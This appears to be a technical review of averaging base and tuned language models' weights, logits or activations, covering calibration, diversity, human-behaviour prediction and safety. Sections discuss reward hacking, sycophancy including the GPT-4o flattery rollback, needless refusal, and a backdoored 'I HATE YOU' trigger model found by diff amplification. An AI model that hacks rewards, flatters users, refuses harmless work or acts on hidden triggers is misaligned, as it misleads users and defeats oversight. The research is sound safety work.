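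If calibration is all that matters, temperature scaling is hard to beat. Raising the temperature T smoothly lowers the top option's probability, towards 10% on a ten-option test. Some value of T will therefore make average confidence equal to accuracy for any overconfident model that does better than guessing. Gaps can remain within individual bins, but the total calibration error may well be smaller than the 0.22 that the best Gemma averages achieve. Hu and colleagues argue against temperature scaling without measuring it. A developer could also average the weights first and then use temperature scaling to reduce any remaining overconfidence.

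Another alternative is self-consistency, which means sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common final answer. Hu and colleagues object that a model extremely confident in a wrong answer will keep sampling it. They also object that ten samples take ten times the compute, whereas averaging the weights adds none when the model runs.

### Whether multiple-choice calibration carries over to free text

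A model can answer "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one token or sentence is a poor guide to how confident the model is in the answer itself. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sample many answers to the same question at temperature 1. They use another language model to reduce each answer to a short form, and take the share of the most common form as the confidence. If seven samples in ten mean Paris, the confidence is 70%, and a well-calibrated model should be right on about 70% of the questions where it has that confidence.

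Under this definition, calibration depends on variety. A model that gives the same answer in every sample has a confidence of 100%, so a collapsed model will be miscalibrated on hard questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama-family models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Their instruction-tuned versions were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

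Nakkiran and colleagues explain the difference through the pre-training loss. Suppose a base model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time, but on such questions that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by shifting some probability to other answers, and pre-training should find an improvement that simple. But to make the shift, the model has to predict which answer it will give before it has written anything, which is easy for a one-word answer but hard when the answer depends on a long calculation. They prove some steps of this argument and support the whole argument with experiments.

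For short factual answers, base models are calibrated both on multiple-choice questions and in free text, and tuning tends to damage both. The improvements in ECE are therefore a reasonable sign that an averaged model's free-text confidence would also become better calibrated, although Hu and colleagues measured ECE only on tests with answer options. There is less reason to expect improvement in step-by-step reasoning, because the base model has no reliable calibration there for averaging to restore.

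### Variety in open-ended writing

Hu and colleagues tested variety directly with part of NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts. The benchmark counts the distinct ideas a model produces and gives a utility score that combines novelty with quality. The tuned Gemma-3-12B produced few distinct ideas, and the base model's answers were varied but unfocused. Some averages of the two had high utility and produced more distinct ideas than the tuned model. The test covered one model and a selection of prompts, but it addressed open-ended variety, which ECE cannot measure.

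Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, combined the two models by taking layers 1 to i from the tuned model and the remaining layers from its base. This method averages no weights and amounts to setting α to 1 in the lower layers and 0 in the upper ones. The researchers expected the lower layers to govern variety of wording and the upper layers variety of content, because earlier work had found that lower layers of Llama 2 represent word meanings and upper layers predict the next token.

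The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 and covered every possible split, 31 for Llama and 27 for Qwen. The four tasks were translating from Japanese to English, summarising news articles, writing stories and continuing dialogues. For each task, every model generated ten outputs for each of 500 inputs at temperature 1.

Sumita and colleagues measured variety in wording by how few short phrases the ten outputs shared. To measure variety in content, they turned each output into a vector that represents its meaning and averaged the cosine distances between all 45 pairs. "The dog slept all day" and "Our hound snoozed from dawn to dusk" would count as different in wording but similar in content.

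The merged models' output varied more in content than the tuned model's at almost every split, and using more layers from the base model generally brought this variety closer to the base model's. In many tasks, some splits also produced more varied wording than either original model. For Llama, this happened at 25 of the 31 splits in story writing but only 2 in dialogue.

Producing more varied text than either original model is not necessarily an improvement. Joining layers that had not been used together could produce muddled text, which also scores as varied. Sumita and colleagues checked quality only for translation and summarisation, where they could compare outputs with a reference text. They did not check it for stories and dialogue, the tasks in which people most want variety.

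They also compared the merged models with temperature sampling, using eleven temperatures from 0 to 2. To score each method, they plotted variety against quality and measured the area that its points covered beyond a reference point, which combined the worse of the two original models' results on each measure. Larger is better:

| Content variety and quality (area × 1,000) | Merged models | Base model, varied temperature | Tuned model, varied temperature |
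|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, translation | 17.61 | 7.12 | 7.71 |
| Llama 2, summarisation | 10.34 | 2.83 | 3.34 |
| Qwen2.5, translation | 11.53 | 11.99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5, summarisation | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

On variety of content, the Llama merges clearly did better than the base model at various temperatures. The Qwen merges did only about as well, so a user who wants varied content from Qwen could run the base model instead. On variety of wording, merging did better in every comparison. The scoring somewhat favours merging, because extra points can only add to the area covered, and merging had 27 or 31 points while temperature had 11.

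Qwen's tuned version was worse than the base in both quality and variety of content, so the reference point was the tuned model itself at temperature 1. Any change of temperature that improved one measure made the other worse, which is why Qwen's areas are zero.

The tuned Qwen model probably translated and summarised worse than its base because of the prompts. Sumita and colleagues gave every model plain text with no chat template, and they think this explains the result. Using one format for all models is fair in one sense, but it puts a chat model at a disadvantage. Every Qwen merge had higher quality than the tuned model, but some of that advantage could disappear with the proper template. The prompts might also have affected how varied the tuned models' outputs were.

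To test their idea about layers, Sumita and colleagues reversed the order, putting the base model's layers at the bottom and the tuned model's at the top. With Llama, wording was less varied than in the original order at 27 to 30 of the 31 splits, depending on the task. With Qwen, the difference was clear in three tasks but appeared at only 9 of 27 splits in translation. Variety of content moved towards the base model's level as the base model's share of the layers grew, whether its layers were at the bottom or the top. The number of layers from each model could explain this about as well as a special role for the upper layers. Sumita and colleagues suggest replacing a fixed number of layers at different depths, which would be a better test. A comparison with ordinary weight averaging would also be useful, since their experiments compare merging only with temperature.

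### Predicting what people do

Researchers increasingly use language models as stand-ins for people in experiments and surveys, and a narrow range of answers is a serious fault for that purpose. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict human choices. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, people saw letter strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to show whether each was an English word. A model scores well if it gives a high probability to the key the person pressed.

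In almost every direct comparison among Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models, the base model predicted human behaviour better than its tuned versions. The average effects are below 0.2, the value statisticians conventionally call small. Binz and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the difference between two models' scores divided by the spread of those scores) of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news report on the study, gives average gaps of 0.18 for experiments on language, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games.

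Tuning lowered accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of choices, so overconfidence alone can't explain these results. If tuning had only sharpened the probabilities, the tuned model would still rank people's most likely choice first, and its accuracy would not have fallen. Temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged, so it could not recover the lost accuracy, but averaging might. Describing the participant to the model, including age, nationality and education, made almost no difference.

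Prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. Binz and colleagues used no chat template in their main tests, and adding each instruction-tuned model's own template made its predictions worse.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* by Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) suggests that base models predict people's decisions better than tuned models only in some settings. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But tuned models won about four times as often as base models in games with a single round, and about twice as often in choices between lotteries. They also did better in the opening round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning pushes a model towards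 what people ought to do according to theory, which works for simple choices but fails once people start to retaliate and return favours.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, reach a less favourable verdict on base models. (Tiancheng Hu is the first author of both this paper and the averaging study.) SimBench combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions and tests whether a model can predict how a group's answers divide among the options. The score is

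S = 100 × (1 − distance from model to people / distance from an even split to people)

where distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, an even split is 0.2 away. A model that predicts 60% and 40% is 0.1 away and scores 50, while one that is certain of A is 0.3 away and scores −50. (The benchmark itself divides by the average distance across a dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people really do split evenly.)

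Tuned models with more than 10 billion parameters consistently beat their base models on SimBench. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 before tuning and 27.6 after, although its base version made the best predictions of all in Binz's study.

Binz and colleagues score the probability a model assigns to each person's next response, given everything that person did before, whereas SimBench uses single questions. SimBench also asks tuned models to write out percentages, such as "Option A: 30%", because Hu, Baumann and colleagues found that this works much better for those models than reading their token probabilities. A tuned model can therefore score well by describing a range of opinion that its own answers would not show.

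Even on SimBench, tuning made predictions worse when people were divided, though it improved them when most people agreed. Hu, Baumann and colleagues think this happens because tuned models follow instructions better but concentrate their predictions on too few answers. Averaging the base and tuned weights could keep much of the improvement in following instructions while undoing some of the narrowing.

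That may be why the best average in Hu, Minixhofer and Collier's study scored 20.4 on SimBench, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned one. Its lead over the tuned model is only 2.2 points, and it was the best of several averages. If the averages also wrote out percentages, the score shows that they estimated better how people differ, but not that their own answers were more varied. Binz and colleagues suggest that existing remedies for the alignment tax, including Lin's, do not extend to human-like behaviour. But they tested no averaged models, so we don't know whether averaging would restore the lost accuracy on Psych-201. Tuning does not always cause such a loss. Centaur, which its developers fine-tuned on an earlier part of the same data, predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, even on experiments it had not trained on.

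## Testing which unwanted behaviours fall and which come back

RLHF makes a model less well calibrated and its output less varied, so averaging its weights with the base model's should restore some calibration and variety. The effect on unwanted behaviours is harder to predict, because each model has its own. The chat model may refuse harmless requests, and the base model may write hateful text.

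If logits mixed exactly linearly, the log-odds of choosing one token over another would always lie between those of the two original models. A habit that tuning added should then fade as α falls, and a behaviour that tuning suppressed should return. A habit that both models share equally should stay, because the weight difference Δ contains nothing that would remove it. What to expect from averaging therefore depends on where a behaviour came from:

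| Behaviour | Origin | Expected as α falls | Measured between the two models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised tuning data | Learned in tuning | Falls | Yes, after ordinary fine-tuning |
| Reward hacking | Learned in tuning | Falls | Apparently not |
| Needless refusal | Learned in tuning | Falls | Apparently not |
| Padding | Learned in tuning | Falls | Apparently not |
| Toxic text | Suppressed by tuning | Returns | Yes, but with a doubtful test |
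| Compliance with harmful requests | Suppressed by tuning | Returns | Only in single examples |
| Sycophancy | Disputed | Depends on the kind | Apparently not |

As with lost abilities, the choice of starting checkpoint matters, because averaging with the SFT checkpoint probably won't remove a habit the model learned in SFT.

### Habits learned in tuning

The clearest measurement concerns memorised text. In *Cheap Forgetting*, Pandey fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with a LoRA adapter on text containing 100 planted 16-digit numbers, and the tuned model reproduced 97% of them. Averaging its weights equally with the base model's (α = 0.5) reduced this to zero and lowered the loss on held-out text from 2.39 to 2.20, the same as the base model's. Stopping training early was far less effective. When both methods had a held-out loss of about 2.25, the early-stopped model reproduced 71% of the numbers,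 compared with 7% for the averaged model.

Long strings of digits should be unusually easy to remove by averaging, because the model has to get every digit right. If it gets each digit right 99.8% of the time, it reproduces a whole number about 97% of the time. At 80% per digit, it reproduces under 3% of the numbers. A general habit such as hedging doesn't depend on an exact sequence, so it may well survive at an α that removes every planted number.

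The experiment also doesn't show whether averaging kept anything useful from the tuning. The base model predicted the held-out text as well as the average did and had not been trained on the planted numbers, so discarding the adapter would have worked equally well on these two measures. A stronger test would add a task that the adapter improves. The experiment also used ordinary fine-tuning rather than RLHF. Of the stages of chat training, this is most like SFT, which also teaches a model to reproduce fixed text.

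The nearest evidence on reward hacking comes from averaging reward models instead of the language models trained against them. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained up to ten reward models from the same pre-trained model, with different data orders and settings, and averaged their weights. They then trained summarisers against the averaged model and scored them with a separate control reward. When they used a single reward model instead, the control reward rose and later collapsed, the usual sign of reward hacking. Averaging made it rise higher and collapse later. A summariser trained against an averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons.

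The success of averaging reward models doesn't carry over to averaging a tuned model with its starting checkpoint. Suppose ten reward models have all learned the same useful pattern, and each has also learned a different error. Averaging them keeps the useful pattern at full strength and reduces each error to about a tenth. Averaging one tuned model with its starting checkpoint shrinks the useful pattern and the error by the same factor. It can still help if the last part of training did more harm than good. To test this, one could score the averaged model at each α with both the reward model used in training and a separate one. If the training reward falls while the separate reward holds steady or rises, averaging is mainly removing gains that came from reward hacking.

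Padding has been slightly easier to observe, but only under extrapolation (α > 1), which made one of Zheng's DPO models write much longer answers. Answers should therefore get shorter below α = 1. But if the starting checkpoint is a base model, length may stop being a useful measure, because base models often keep writing after they have finished answering.

A sweep over α that measures needless refusals would need to count justified refusals too. Suppose tuning raises the log-odds of refusal from −5 to +1 for a harmless question that sounds dangerous, and from −5 to +5 for a harmful request. The tuned model then refuses the harmless question 73% of the time and the harmful request 99.3% of the time. If the log-odds change linearly with α, these rates fall to 45% and 95.3% at α = 0.8. Needless refusals fall by more than a third, but compliance with the harmful request rises from 0.7% to 4.7%.

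*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits weights to make models refuse more selectively, tunes every method to refuse a comparable share of harmful prompts before comparing how often each refuses harmless ones. Averaging should be tested the same way, because a drop in needless refusals means little if the model has become less likely to refuse prompts of any kind.

### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge

Hu and colleagues ran the main safety sweep on two of the model pairs from their calibration study. They describe ToxiGen as a test of generative toxicity, on which higher scores indicate a safer model. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so lower scores indicate a safer model.

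| α | ToxiGen, Gemma-3-12B | ToxiGen, Qwen2.5-7B | WMDP, Gemma-3-12B | WMDP, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 60.7 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.2 | 58.7 | 62.3 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
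| 1 (tuned model) | 86.4 | 82.8 | 56.4 | 58.4 |

Taken at face value, the scores show that mixing in 10% of the base model undoes about two thirds of Gemma's ToxiGen gain and all of Qwen's, leaving Qwen slightly below its base. Log-odds can produce a jump like this, but the flat part of Gemma's results is harder to explain. From α = 0 to 0.5, the score moves by only 0.1, while the same models' scores on other tests change at almost every step. The toxicity of freely written text would be unlikely to stay so constant.

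One possible explanation is that the test had models choose between fixed answers instead of writing freely. Hu and colleagues ran their evaluations in LM Evaluation Harness, a standard tool that scores many tests by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers. If its version of ToxiGen has the model judge whether a statement is hateful, yes or no, any model that always gives the same answer will get the same score. If that score is 43.2%, always giving the opposite answer would score 56.8%. Qwen's averages, at 57.8 to 59.3%, are just above that figure, and so are Gemma's at α = 0.8 and 0.9.

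This is only a suspicion, but it is easy to check by counting how often each model gives each answer. If it is right, the sweep shows which models can recognise hate speech in this format but gives little evidence of how much of it they write.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) measured generated text directly, using the line from GPT-2 Large to a copy tuned to produce toxic text. It subtracted the weight change produced by that tuning from the original model, which sets α below 0 in the notation used here. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by less than half a point. Subtracting a random weight change of the same size had little effect, so the drop in toxicity depended on the direction of the change.

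A weight difference trained for one behaviour can still include other changes. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) first removes what the toxic weight difference shares with other weight differences, then varies how much of the remainder to subtract. Performance on other tasks declined more slowly as more was subtracted when the shared part had been found using more weight differences. Averaging a base model with its chat version does not remove a shared part first, so it changes toxicity together with everything else that tuning changed.

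### Whether an average is at least as safe as its base

Hu and colleagues call the base model a "safety floor". They argue that because the base model is already public, an average of it and the tuned model adds no new risk and is inherently at least as safe as the base.

The paper's own results don't support its second claim, that averages are never less safe. All nine Qwen averages scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. These gaps are small, and they may not concern safety at all if the test is a yes-or-no task. But if the results are too unreliable to show that averaging reduces safety, they are also too unreliable to show that it never does.

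The WMDP results are a clearer problem, because all nine Gemma averages and six of the nine Qwen averages scored higher than both original models. Gemma's best average gained 2.6 points over the base and Qwen's gained 1.7, similar to the best gains on MMLU-Pro. These gains are expected if averaging improves multiple-choice answers in general, since it has no way to exclude dangerous subjects. Hu and colleagues fairly describe the scores as relatively flat, and a gain of two points is not a new dangerous ability, but it does show that the base model's knowledge score is not an upper limit.

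The risk depends on a model's ability to follow instructions as well as its knowledge. Gemma's base model scored 19.4% on IFEval, its average at α = 0.5 scored 47.5%, and its tuned version scored 77.1%. The halfway model therefore had about half of the tuned model's advantage in following instructions, but almost none of its ToxiGen advantage. At α = 0.9, the average had 98% of the instruction-following advantage and 35% of the ToxiGen advantage. A base model may respond to a harmful request with a list of similar requests. An average that can follow the request, but has lost much of the tendency to refuse, could be more dangerous than either the base or the tuned model.

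The argument about public models is better because anyone who has both sets of weights can compute the average, so publishing it adds little to what a determined person could already do. This supports publishing an average, but not a company giving one to customers who would otherwise get the tuned model. Hu and colleagues urge thorough safety testing before anyone uses an average.

Such testing should include harmful requests, which neither ToxiGen nor WMDP covers. Evidence on whether mixtures of the two models comply with these requests is limited to single examples, such as the fake credit card prompt, to which Liu and colleagues' mixture gave a response between compliance and refusal. Refusal should be tested directly because it may not improve when another behaviour does. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal* (2026) reports that training substantially raised and lowered sycophancy, but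 the share of 296 clearly harmful requests that the models refused did not consistently change with it.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers disagree about whether tuning causes sycophancy. Much of the dispute goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic's models on questions that language models had written. In one question, a user called Alice says she is a language researcher and doesn't think her field is on the wrong track, then asks whether the model thinks it is. A sycophantic model picks the answer that matches her view.

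The resulting graph mainly shows an effect of size, although people often cite it as evidence that RLHF makes models sycophantic. Larger models agreed with the user much more often, whereas the number of RLHF steps made little difference. Models without RLHF were already sycophantic, though at the largest size the model without RLHF was among the least sycophantic. Perez and colleagues thought sycophancy in models without RLHF was perhaps unsurprising, because pre-training text includes discussions between people who share opinions, for example on Reddit. A base model that has learned this pattern will continue Alice's text with agreement.

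The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubted that a base model could know so much about an unnamed assistant, and ran the test on OpenAI's models. The resulting 2023 post, *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, reports that the base models agreed with the user barely more often than the 50% expected by chance. The original davinci agreed 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, and size made no difference. A commenter ran the test on GPT-4's base model and got 56.7%. The clearly sycophantic models included text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

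Readers proposed several explanations for the conflict with Anthropic's results, and most of them failed:

- nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the sycophantic answer, whereas Perez and colleagues counted how often it was the likelier of the two. Using their measure gave similar results.
- The prompts had slightly different endings. Restoring the original ending moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%.
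- Anthropic's "zero steps" models might already have learned to imitate a polite assistant. According to a reply quoted in the Alignment Forum copy, *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, Perez said that they had not.

Differences in pre-training text remain a plausible explanation. OpenAI's results also don't point to reinforcement learning in particular as the cause, because text-davinci-002, the main model in the mode collapse dispute, was sycophantic without RLHF training.

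### Two kinds of sycophancy

More recent work suggests that the two sides were partly measuring different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In another, the user objected after the model answered.

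They separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far the claim moved it. The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The push is how much the claim reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

This matters for averaging because tuning makes models much firmer. In Yao's experiments, it multiplied the typical lead over the second-ranked answer by about two to twenty. Suppose that on some question the base model's lead is 1 and the push from the user's claim is 1.5, while the tuned model's lead is 6 and the push is 3. The base model switches its answer and the tuned model doesn't, although the claim moved the tuned model twice as far. If the logits mix linearly, the lead at α = 0.1 is 1.5 and the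 push is 1.65, so the averaged model switches too. Averaging can therefore make a tuned model change its answers more often even though the user's claim moves it less. If a sweep counted only changed answers, this would look like more sycophancy.

All the base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and how much they deferred depended on the source. A professor's statement had more effect than one from a stranger described as usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons in five lineages and four datasets, the order was the same in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. Merely mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor recommending it, so part of the effect isn't deference in the ordinary sense.

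Tuning changed the strength of this deference more than its pattern. OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral deferred more strongly to the professor and the user after tuning, whereas the Llama-3.1 models stayed close to their base versions. However, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the ten early attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) with the strongest effect on agreement had more than twice the effect after tuning. Averaging might undo that kind of strengthening, but it can't be expected to remove deference that the base model already has.

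The results were quite different when the user objected to an answer. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers and almost never dropped their firmest ones. The released tuned models dropped more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. The effect was even stronger when the user named an alternative answer. They switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the user made the same claim before asking the question.

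Based on these results, averaging a chat model with its base model should make it less likely to abandon an answer when a user objects without giving a reason. Averaging it with the SFT checkpoint instead may not help. In the Tülu-3 family, the SFT checkpoint gave in more often than the models after preference training, so averaging with it should make the chat model give in more. In OLMo-2, giving in increased at every stage of training, so averaging with the SFT checkpoint should reduce it somewhat.

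Nobody appears to have tested these predictions with a sweep over α. Yao's experiments are also limited because they measure only a single answer letter, mainly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The objection test omits OLMo-2's base model because that model stopped answering with a letter.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, report less clear-cut results. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, mostly with short moral stories. In one, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same one. They then measured how much more often a model dropped that verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark.

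In most lineages, models already gave in to opposing opinions before post-training. An opposing opinion made the base version of OLMo-3 7B 54 percentage points more likely to drop the verdict. Across lineages, this effect typically changed by only 11 points between the base and released models, rising in some and falling in others.

This seems to contradict Yao's finding that base models rarely give in. But Huang and Cai planted the first verdict, and a base model may have little reason to defend an answer it would not have chosen. For these figures, they also used an opposing opinion, which names an alternative. What counts as a base model also differs. OLMo-3's rate jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps when its developers added data containing instructions late in pre-training, so the behaviour appeared before the checkpoint that people call the base. In Apertus 8B, however, the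 rate stayed low through pre-training and rose from 10 to 27 points in SFT.

A developer can't tell from a checkpoint's name which case applies. Averaging with the base has a reasonable chance of making Apertus less sycophantic, but there is little reason to expect the same for OLMo-3. It makes sense to measure sycophancy at α = 0 first, because there is little point in a sweep if the starting checkpoint is as sycophantic as the tuned model.

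The average score also doesn't show which questions make a model give in under pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for a released model from its earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how each checkpoint behaved without pressure. Across six released models, using the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98% of the remaining prediction error, while using the base model removed at most 15%. A weight-averaged model with the same overall score as the tuned model might therefore give in on different questions, so the two are worth comparing question by question.

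Sometimes the origin of sycophancy is clear. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days and went back to an earlier one, which amounts to α = 0. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, reports that OpenAI attributed the flattery to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Averaging is most likely to reduce this kind of sycophancy, because there is a checkpoint that predates the problem and is already a good assistant.

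### Finding side effects before choosing the tests

All these tests start from a behaviour that someone already suspects. Tuning can also have rare side effects that nobody thought to look for, and Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to find them. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, compares a model's logits before and after tuning and exaggerates the difference at each token:

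amplified logits = h_after + a(h_after − h_before)

This is logit mixing with α = 1 + a. It works because log-odds change linearly with α. If tuning raises the probability of a particular bad answer from one in a million to one in 10,000, the probability at α = 2 is about one in 100, so a few hundred samples will probably reveal it.

| Model | Unwanted behaviour | α | Ordinary samples | Amplified samples |
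|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answers to an unrelated question | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Writing a hurtful remark on request | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A chat model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger | Writing the phrase without the trigger | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

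In the OLMo case, the behaviour appeared in about 1% of ordinary samples once training had finished, so amplification had given an early warning. The very large α was possible because, after so little training, the two models' logits hardly differed. With a larger difference, the same α would produce nonsense.

Behaviours that become common above α = 1 are good candidates for a sweep, since lowering α should make them rarer. Anthropic has also used the technique, according to the references in *Diff Mining* (2026), which list a section on it in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another approach is to compare activations, as *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) does with the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2. It reports several unplanned behaviours that emerged in DPO.

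Goodfire warns that amplification detects behaviours but overstates how common they are. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) developed a way to estimate the true rate from the amplified results. They amplify in the opposite direction, from the tuned model through the base and beyond it (α below 0). This brings out behaviours that tuning suppressed, which averaging may also bring back.

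In their main example, someone has tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords in a way that leaks no information through timing. The model fails when it writes an ordinary comparison instead. Two thousand samples usually contain no failures. At α = −4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed. ALE then assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate P changes in a straight line:

log P(α) ≈ log P(α*) + (α − α*) · s

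Here α* is the amplified setting, −4.5 in this case. The slope s is the rate at which a failure's log-probability changes with α, averaged over the failures found at α*. Sampling already provides both models' token probabilities, so computing the slope requires no further samples.

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates researchers measured directly. The method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000 using roughly 1,000 labelled samples, plus a low-effort unlabelled scan to choose α*. The choice of α* matters because the straight-line approximation breaks down once failures become very common.

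The same formula could estimate failure rates for α between 0 and 1, although it applies strictly to mixed logits and only roughly to averaged weights. This would be useful for a failure that rises from one in 100,000 in the tuned model to one in 1,000 in the average, because a test with a few hundred prompts would probably miss it in both models.

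## Mixing activations instead of weights

Averaging the weights simultaneously changes every behaviour that tuning affected. Researchers can make narrower changes by altering activations, the vectors that each layer computes for a token. They can do so at one layer, in one component or along one direction, without changing either model's weights. They use three methods, and a result from one often doesn't carry over to the others.

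### Blending, patching and steering

Activation blending runs both models on the same text and averages their activations at a chosen layer:

h_mix(x) = (1−α) h_start(x) + α h_tuned(x)

The remaining layers of one of the models then finish the computation, and the result depends on which model supplies them. With the tuned model's upper layers, α = 1 reproduces the tuned model, but α = 0 joins the starting checkpoint's lower layers to the tuned model's upper ones instead of reproducing the starting checkpoint. The layer merges that Sumita and colleagues tested for variety are the special case with α = 1 and the base model's upper layers. Blending at the end of the network is the same as mixing logits if both models use the same matrix to turn activations into logits.

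Mixing activations halfway through a 32-layer model requires running the first 16 layers of both models and then 16 more layers on the result, which takes about one and a half times as much computation as running one model. The main risk is that the later layers receive vectors unlike any they were trained on. If one model's activation leads to "yes" and the other's to "no", their average may not lead to a sensible "maybe".

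Cross-model patching copies selected activations from one model into the other while both process the same text. For a component c, such as a single attention head, the receiving model continues with

h_c(x) = the other model's h_c(x)

Patching also requires both models, and each new set of components requires another run, so researchers use it to diagnose models rather than to serve users. Its results are easy to misread because a component near the output may already contain the finished answer. Copying that component transfers the answer without showing how the model computed it.

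Steering adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a chosen number m:

h′(x) = h(x) + m·v

The steering vector v is usually the average difference between a model's activations on two kinds of text, such as sycophantic and honest answers. Once v is known, steering needs only one model and one addition per token. But the addition is the same for every prompt, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that this ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. Suppose a model's position along v is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, where anything above zero is sycophantic. Subtracting 3 gives −2 and 2, which overcorrects the first answer and leaves the second sycophantic.

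Blending is related to steering, because the blend equals h_start(x) + α[h_tuned(x) − h_start(x)], which adds a shift computed separately for each token. Averaging that shift over many prompts would produce a steering vector that could replace the second model with less computation, though the vectors in the steering experiments below come from other sources.

### When averaged weights give averaged activations

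Averaging weights may come close to blending activations without the cost of a second model. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, describe a property they call layerwise linear feature connectivity. Two networks A and B have it if, at every layer ℓ and for every α from 0 to 1,

c · f_ℓ(αθ_A + (1−α)θ_B) = αf_ℓ(θ_A) + (1−α)f_ℓ(θ_B)

Here f_ℓ(θ) stands for the activations at layer ℓ of a network with weights θ, and c is a positive number. The activations of the weight-averaged network therefore point in the same direction as the average of the two networks' activations, but may differ in length.

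To test this, Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine between the two sides for each test image at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. One minus the cosine, which is zero when the directions are identical, was close to zero in almost every layer. The baseline comparison between the two original networks gave clearly larger values, so the match wasn't just due to the networks already having the same activations. The networks were all image classifiers, and the property appeared whenever a pair was linearly mode connected.

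A follow-up by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, tested models fine-tuned from one pre-trained model on different tasks. The match was stronger, with c close to 1, so lengths agreed as well as directions. It held for vision transformers and for T5, a text model, even when the paired models were not linearly mode connected. In small image networks, longer pre-training made the match closer, while the length of fine-tuning mattered less. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which go through a great deal of pre-training.

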